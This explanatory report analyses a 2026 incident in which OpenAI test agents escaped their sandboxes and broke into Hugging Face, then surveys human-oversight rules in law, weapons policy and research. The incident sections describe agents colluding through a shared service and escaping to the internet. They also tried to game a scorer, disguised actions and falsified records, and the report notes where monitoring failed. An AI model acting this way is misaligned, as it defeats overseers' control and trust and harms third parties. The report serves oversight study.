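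OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Hugging Face gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later released a detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI also allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It does not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the details of OpenAI's alerts and decisions come mainly from OpenAI.

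### A test that some agents couldn't pass

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out the filters that normally block hacking and relied instead on limits set in advance. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct access to the internet, but all could use a shared service that supplied software packages.

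According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck left each other messages through the package service and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and they used these along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in.

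The agents copied internal credentials and four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers they needed to submit, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never added such a check.

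### Nine days to recognise its own agents

All times in this timeline are UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Take administrator control of OpenAI's package service | OpenAI staff investigate an alert and decide that the test needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Overload the service until it fails | Staff find the intrusion, repair the service and restart the tests |
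| 8 July | Reach the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Run their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Take their last recorded action | Hugging Face has cut their network access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Break further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI receives an alert |
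| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face shut the agents out about two and a half days after they first obtained its internal data. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, more than eight days after that first theft and too late to stop anything at Hugging Face. OpenAI took another day to connect the alert to the break-in.

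Even then, OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened next from a talk by the company. While investigating the alert about its own systems, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its evidence, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

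A security adviser quoted in IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) calls this "a failure of monitoring, attribution, and disclosure". The criticisms of monitoring and attribution seem fair. The criticism of disclosure is weaker, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later.

A much longer delay followed agents' access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access only in August, at least 44 days later. Staff can't veto an action they learn about weeks afterwards, however quickly they then respond.

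### Too much for people to read

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute. A person who took 30 seconds to read each one would need 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to read them all.

About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, around 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned it. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

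Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the attack and its preparation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that 7,677 of them fell on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Three reviewers working round the clock could have spent about 30 seconds on each of that day's actions. But they would first have had to separate these actions from ordinary traffic, and the agents had encoded much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

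Once inside, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, on a weekend.

Even the investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' work, each of them extremely long, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The records weren't entirely trustworthy either. Some agents had looked for ways to disguise their actions from the scorer, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that it found little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers.

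Nobody could have approved actions one by one at this rate, but that doesn't explain why the veto failed. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so any message between them was a sign that something was wrong, and a supervisor didn't have to read all 70,000 to see it.

### The alerts that didn't stop the tests

Several weeks earlier, on 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a previous message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Agents first used the package service to get onto the internet at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

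The clearest chance to intervene came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One possible reason is that the test was about hacking, so signs of hacking looked normal. The alarm worked and people had time to think, but they made the wrong decision. The agents kept administrator control of the service for another week.

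On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders investigated again and found the intrusion. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew about. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the managers responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

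The alert of 19 July did lead staff to stop the tests, but they only began doing so five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of one of the machines the package service ran on and created an administrator account for themselves.

OpenAI had trouble at every stage of its response, from noticing to acting. Its monitoring covered network and login activity. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mainly on staff's coding agents, not on research tests. What one team learned didn't reach the managers who needed it, and staff understood an alert correctly but then misjudged it.

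OpenAI was also slow to stop the tests. It is now building a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company, which suggests that its staff had no quick way to do so in July. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible for the attack, but then found another version still in use on 29 July.

Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for disconnecting their system either. SANS, which trains security professionals, describes a post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident that recommends naming a person responsible for each agent and agreeing beforehand who may shut it down.

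### How Hugging Face caught the attack

Hugging Face was better at noticing, partly because it used a language model to sort its security alerts. The link between several alerts revealed the attack, but too late to prevent the theft. According to noze, several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody had raised their priority, so staff didn't see how they fitted together while the attack was spreading. Hugging Face hasn't said when the first warning came, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to respond.

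Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack, and it says the reconstruction took hours instead of days. That is plausible, since a person who spent 30 seconds on each of 17,600 actions would need about 147 hours.

The company first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safety filters blocked it because material from a real attack looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The filters had slowed down the victim but not the attacking agents, which were running without them.

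### A maintainer who refused

A person did stop an agent in another incident that month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. One agent's malicious code reached a human maintainer, who decides what goes into a piece of software, and the maintainer rejected it. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described an incident involving the Institute as separate from the one at Hugging Face.

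Here the maintainer had to approve the action before it happened, so the maintainer didn't have to be fast. At OpenAI, the agents kept acting while people were still deciding what to do.

Even so, the Institute warned against relying on such a barrier, and one refusal is very little evidence of how often maintainers miss malicious code. A maintainer who catches only one malicious change in five would have a 20% chance of catching the first one. An agent can also try other projects. If it approached ten and each maintainer had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepted the code would be 65%.

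### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and at first cut off all outside network access from the environment where the tests had run. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

It has since tightened the limits it sets in advance. The riskiest tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, and two separate layers of network controls are meant to enforce this. In July the agents got out through a single shared service, and when one flaw was repaired, they looked for another. Unlike an insulin pump or a cooling system, a capable agent can attack the limits placed on it.

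OpenAI is also extending its checks on models' written reasoning and aims to cover every model that has access to tools. Its target is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

That hour would have been useful in July, when nearly two hours passed at Hugging Face between the agents' first command and the first confirmation that they were running commands on several servers. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks ahead and didn't prevent anything. The more important change may be that staff now need a reason to let a test continue. In June, continuing was apparently the default.

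The new rule will take a lot of staff time if there are many false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would get 20 false alerts, and dismissing them at half an hour each would take ten hours. People who spend their nights dismissing false alerts may also develop approval fatigue.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a serious alert.

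Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and improved its alerts. A serious warning now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Whether a faulty test says much about ordinary use

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. An internal prototype that the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part, but without the safeguards customers get.

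OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. It also ran Codex's Auto-review on records of the attack. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

These results make it unlikely that an ordinary customer's agent would behave like the ones in July. But they are preliminary, and they come from OpenAI, which knew what it was looking for. A hundredfold reduction may still leave a few agents that break out. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent had found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that it shared with the rest. But the effect could be larger than a hundredfold, because the agents depended on each other's discoveries and seven might never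 have found the credentials.

The behaviour had also appeared earlier, in tasks that weren't hacking tests. In May, during training, OpenAI gave one agent a spreadsheet task that linked to online files, but gave it no internet access. The agent tried to break into the package service to get the files. Another agent couldn't find a file of protein data that its task required, and left a note asking other agents for it. Ordinary mistakes in the tasks set off the behaviour. Customers also give agents tasks with dead links and missing files, though their agents run with more safeguards.

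According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The logs would still omit incidents nobody had noticed, which for several weeks would have included the Medicare access.

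## Laws and directives that require a human decision

OpenAI decided for itself how closely its staff would watch its agents. In other fields, a law or official directive sets how closely people must oversee AI. Some of these rules require a person to decide each case. Others require only that a person be able to step in, or that senior people approve a system before anyone uses it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

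The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, lending and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system works.

The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
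- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter, because stopping a system isn't always enough, as the Ethiopian Airlines crew found when they switched off MCAS.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to do things such as override or stop an AI system. It doesn't generally require them to use those abilities on a particular decision, so having a person supervise the system with the power to veto its actions can satisfy it. Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions a day. Knowing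 about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, also doesn't necessarily protect people from it.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a camera system produces ten false matches a day, and a checker wrongly confirms one in five. One checker would let through two false matches a day, while two checkers would let through two every five days if their mistakes were unrelated. That is unlikely if both are looking at the same blurred photograph.

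EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the fields where a false match does the most harm.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the first group of systems, including those used in hiring and lending. Until then, nobody will know how strictly regulators will judge whether human oversight is effective.

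### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore allows a system to carry out these decisions directly, with a person available afterwards.

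The word "solely" is difficult to apply when a clerk accepts every recommendation without reading it, because a person has technically taken part. European data protection authorities don't count this as enough human involvement. They expect the person to consider the decision properly and to have the authority and competence to change it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee act on the system's output.

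In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire people. In 2025, the governor had vetoed an earlier bill on AI in the workplace. The word "alone" raises the same question as "solely" in the GDPR, which is how much a person must be involved in the decision. A manager with 200 recommended dismissals to sign in an afternoon has a little over a minute for each, and may formally make every decision without giving it much thought.

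### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

The EU AI Act doesn't cover AI systems that are used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

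The human judgment required concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A person doesn't have to approve each shot, though many people think so. Someone assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack enemy radars within a ten-kilometre square for the next 30 minutes. The commander has exercised judgment about the area, the time and the kind of target, but the drone selects which radar to hit. If a civilian radar switches on after 20 minutes, the commander will have made that judgment without knowing about it. Control exercised in advance usually has this weakness. However, the directive requires a weapon that can't finish within the intended time and area to stop or ask an operator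 before continuing.

The definitions depend on who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Choose a target or a specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and stop an attack |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further is required after activation |

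A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, tests this with the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against one formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If it does, software determines which tanks belonged to the group that a person chose.

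The same drone can also fall into different categories depending on how an armed force uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, advertises its Altius drone as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice an operator makes the final decision on each attack. If an armed force changed that procedure, the drone would become more autonomous without any change to its software.

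### Reviews, exceptions and a waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the armed forces start using them. The officials check, among other things, that tests are realistic and that trained operators can understand the controls. Each approval covers a type of weapon, so it may apply to thousands of later shots.

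If engineers change the algorithms or the targets so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval, the officials must review it again. For a weapon that relies on a learned model, the need for another review after retraining depends on whether retraining counts as a substantial change.

Some weapons can skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if the targets are equipment rather than people
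- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exception for massed attacks makes sense when a crew has no time to approve every shot. But it allows only equipment as a target, and that limit protects people only if the system identifies targets correctly. In 2003, a Patriot system classified a crewed jet as a missile. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

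The directive does not cover cyber weapons. A military agent that broke into computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would not need this review, no matter how independently it acted.

When the directive appeared, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it sets requirements for autonomous weapons without banning any particular one. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, called it an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks. The Pentagon's position is easier to defend for a gun that shoots down missiles over the sea than for a drone that looks for soldiers in a town. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels" covers both weapons, and Just Security notes that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately flexible.

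The review also needs people to run it. The directive ties the use of AI in weapons to the Pentagon's wider strategy for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 29 of that strategy's 64 tasks incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The sample was small, since the military has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

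### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In a memorandum that month, the Pentagon also called for an "AI-first" fighting force.

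Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it.

Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". On this view, the company knows how its model fails better than a customer does, and shouldn't supply the model for a job in which those failures kill people.

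The Pentagon's argument was mainly about authority. Officials were concerned that Anthropic might disapprove of some operations and try to limit how the armed forces used Claude. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts for its use of force. Armed forces that rely on a model also need to know that the model will keep working during an operation.

These arguments are compatible. Someone could believe both that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets and that Congress, rather than a company, should forbid it from doing so. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, argues that Congress should set the limits. Until Congress does, a supplier's contract may be one of the few outside restrictions on the Pentagon, which can change its own directive.

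The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The models were already helping people plan attacks, though. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* repeats a report that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran.

That is one attack every 86 seconds. If an officer needed 30 minutes to check each target, checking a day's targets would take 500 hours and require 21 officers on duty around the clock. An armed force could supply that many people, so human approval is possible at this pace. Whether it prevents mistakes depends on what the officers can check. Early in the war, the United States struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. It isn't clear whether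 AI proposed that target, but an officer who checked only those records would have approved it.

Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts on 9 March. A district court ruled for the company on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused to suspend the measures while it considered the case. A headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) indicates that an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October. Later that month, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was meanwhile moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

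### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It also requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Military operators can still intervene, because the memorandum requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action.

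The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December. Meanwhile, it has pressed on with autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target for a new drone and robot command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

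The directive defines weapons that choose their own targets and sets out how to get them approved. A defence official told NOTUS that it has always kept a human operator in the loop when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. That is wrong as a description of the directive, but it may be broadly right about current practice. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets.

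Congress may write its own rule on autonomous weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise these weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected their targets. The bill would move the law from requiring human judgment before launch towards requiring people to supervise the weapons and be able to stop them.

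The Senate draft may be hard to apply to the weapons that armed forces most want, because one reason to make a weapon autonomous is that an enemy can jam its radio link. Nobody can stop a drone that has lost contact, although engineers could program it to return or shut down if that happens. Liang reports that the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check the weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

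### Nuclear launch decisions

Governments' promises to keep decisions in human hands go furthest for nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

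In a nuclear launch, unlike in missile defence, waiting is less dangerous than acting on a false alarm. An interceptor that leaves 30 seconds late is useless. But a country whose submarines can survive a first strike can still retaliate hours later, so its leaders don't have to launch on a warning that may be false. Once launched, the missiles can't be called back. A faster machine would mainly give people less time to discover that the warning was false.

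On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Unlike the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado, he had an independent reason to doubt the computer. Petrov's job was to report the warning, not to decide on a launch, and one case doesn't show how often other people would do the same.

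The wording of these promises matters because AI could influence a launch without ordering it. If a model is used to identify missiles on radar, its errors could mislead the president who makes the final decision. The 2022 commitment covers actions that inform the decision, while the ban in the Senate's draft covers only the decision to launch or detonate a weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out of the draft.

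The American position has become less clear. Biden's 2024 rules for AI in national security prohibited removing a person from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The White House rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. The public text of the replacement doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. A December 2024 law states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions, so the change doesn't mean that the United States plans to automate launches. But that provision is a statement of policy, and the international promises aren't backed by inspectors or penalties.

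### Does a required check protect people?

Set side by side, few of these rules require a person to decide every case.

| Rule | What it requires of people | Arrangement it allows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Supervision with veto |
| Article 14, biometric matches | Two people confirm a match separately | Approval before action, with exceptions |
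| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, or review it on request | Human in the loop, or direct execution with an appeal |
| California's 2026 law | Take part in a decision to fire someone | Human in the loop |
| Directive 3000.09 | Judge when and how to use a weapon | Direct execution within limits set in advance |
| Nuclear commitments | Decide on any launch | Human in the loop |

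Lawmakers who require a human decision usually assume that the person will catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can perform the oversight these policies require.

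His second criticism is that the requirement can lead an agency to buy an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because the promise of human review makes the purchase seem safe. If the algorithm then harms people, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to stop it.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the experiments. It pools 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI in them is now old. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, though they still did better than people without AI.

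Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone made a large difference to whether combining them helped. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Letting people make the final decision would therefore add about 40 mistakes per 1,000 reviews compared with using the AI alone. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The people in that experiment were apparently better at recognising when to trust the AI.

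This suggests that if a fixed legal requirement for a human decision protects people because humans are better than the AI at the task, it may stop protecting them when the AI improves. The average result can't show whether a particular law protects people, though, because most of these experiments measured overall accuracy. A reviewer who adds ten small errors and prevents one disaster would lower overall accuracy but still be worth having.

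In a newer experiment, the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. This is a problem for Article 14, which covers hiring and lending and is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

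Kyra Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Their 528 participants picked job candidates of different races equally often when they chose without AI or with an unbiased AI. When a simulated AI favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. Real managers might be more careful, since these participants weren't professional recruiters and nobody got or lost a job. However, the Commission's study did use professionals.

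Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice given to half of the doctors on three of the six cases, and those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others. Similarly, paid testers in Anthropic's 2026 experiment refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

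Human checks can work well when someone designs the whole process around them. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan without AI, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial didn't test AI without radiologists, so it can't show how much they added. It suggests that a second person is most useful on selected cases, whereas the EU's biometric rule requires two people to check every match.

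Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to give evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm in the way proposed. The public could review this evidence before the agency adopted the algorithm. This would take longer, and small agencies might struggle to run the tests, but agencies would measure the extra share of errors that people catch instead of assuming it.

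### Accountability and appeal

Another reason to require a human decision applies even if people make no fewer errors than machines. A person who loses a job or a loan can ask a human decision-maker for reasons, present new facts, and complain to a court or regulator if the answer is poor. Many people also think that someone should take responsibility for a serious decision about another person's life, even if a machine would decide correctly slightly more often.

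A right of appeal also gives reviewers information. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loans, 500 of them wrongly. Spending half an hour reviewing each refusal would take 5,000 hours. If 500 applicants appeal, including 200 of those wrongly refused, reviewing the appeals takes 250 hours. The applicants can also explain what the software didn't know, for example that a gap in their income was parental leave. If the reviewer corrects half of those 200 mistakes, 100 people get their loans.

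The other 400 don't, and 300 of them never appealed. People who lack time, confidence or a good command of the language may be the least likely to complain, so appeals are a poor substitute for an accurate system. People can appeal against a refused loan, but an appeal comes too late for some decisions, such as a missile strike.

How much responsibility the person deserves depends on how they took part. Maurice Chiodo and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* using the *oracle*, a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that answers a program's questions. They treat the person as the oracle and distinguish arrangements by how the program may consult the person.

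| Arrangement | Mathematical counterpart | Example with a loan |
|---|---|---|
| The person only monitors | A total function: the program always reaches an answer by itself | Software decides, and a clerk can switch it off |
| The person acts once, at the end | A many-one reduction: the program asks one question, and the reply is the result | Software prepares the file, and a clerk answers yes or no |
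| The person and program interact throughout | A Turing reduction: the program can ask many questions and use each reply in its next step | Software asks about odd entries, and a clerk's answers change what it examines |

When a clerk only gives a final yes or no, it is easy to name the person who approved the loan, but the software has already chosen which facts the clerk sees. A clerk who answers questions throughout the process has more influence over the result, but if the loan goes wrong, it is harder to work out which of, say, 40 exchanges caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically how the system works.

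They also argue that British and European law concentrates on certain arrangements without recognising how differently they can fail, and that many failures are outside the person's control. A clerk given ten seconds per file would be a scapegoat, like a passenger who suddenly has to take over a self-driving car. The managers who set that pace are responsible for it.

NSPM-11 makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for the lawful use of AI. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, thinks this is the right approach. A commander chooses the weapon, the area and the moment, and so has more control than an operator who has seconds to approve a target. But Horowitz says this approach works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. A commander is accountable only if someone outside the chain of command can find out what the weapon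 did and act on it.
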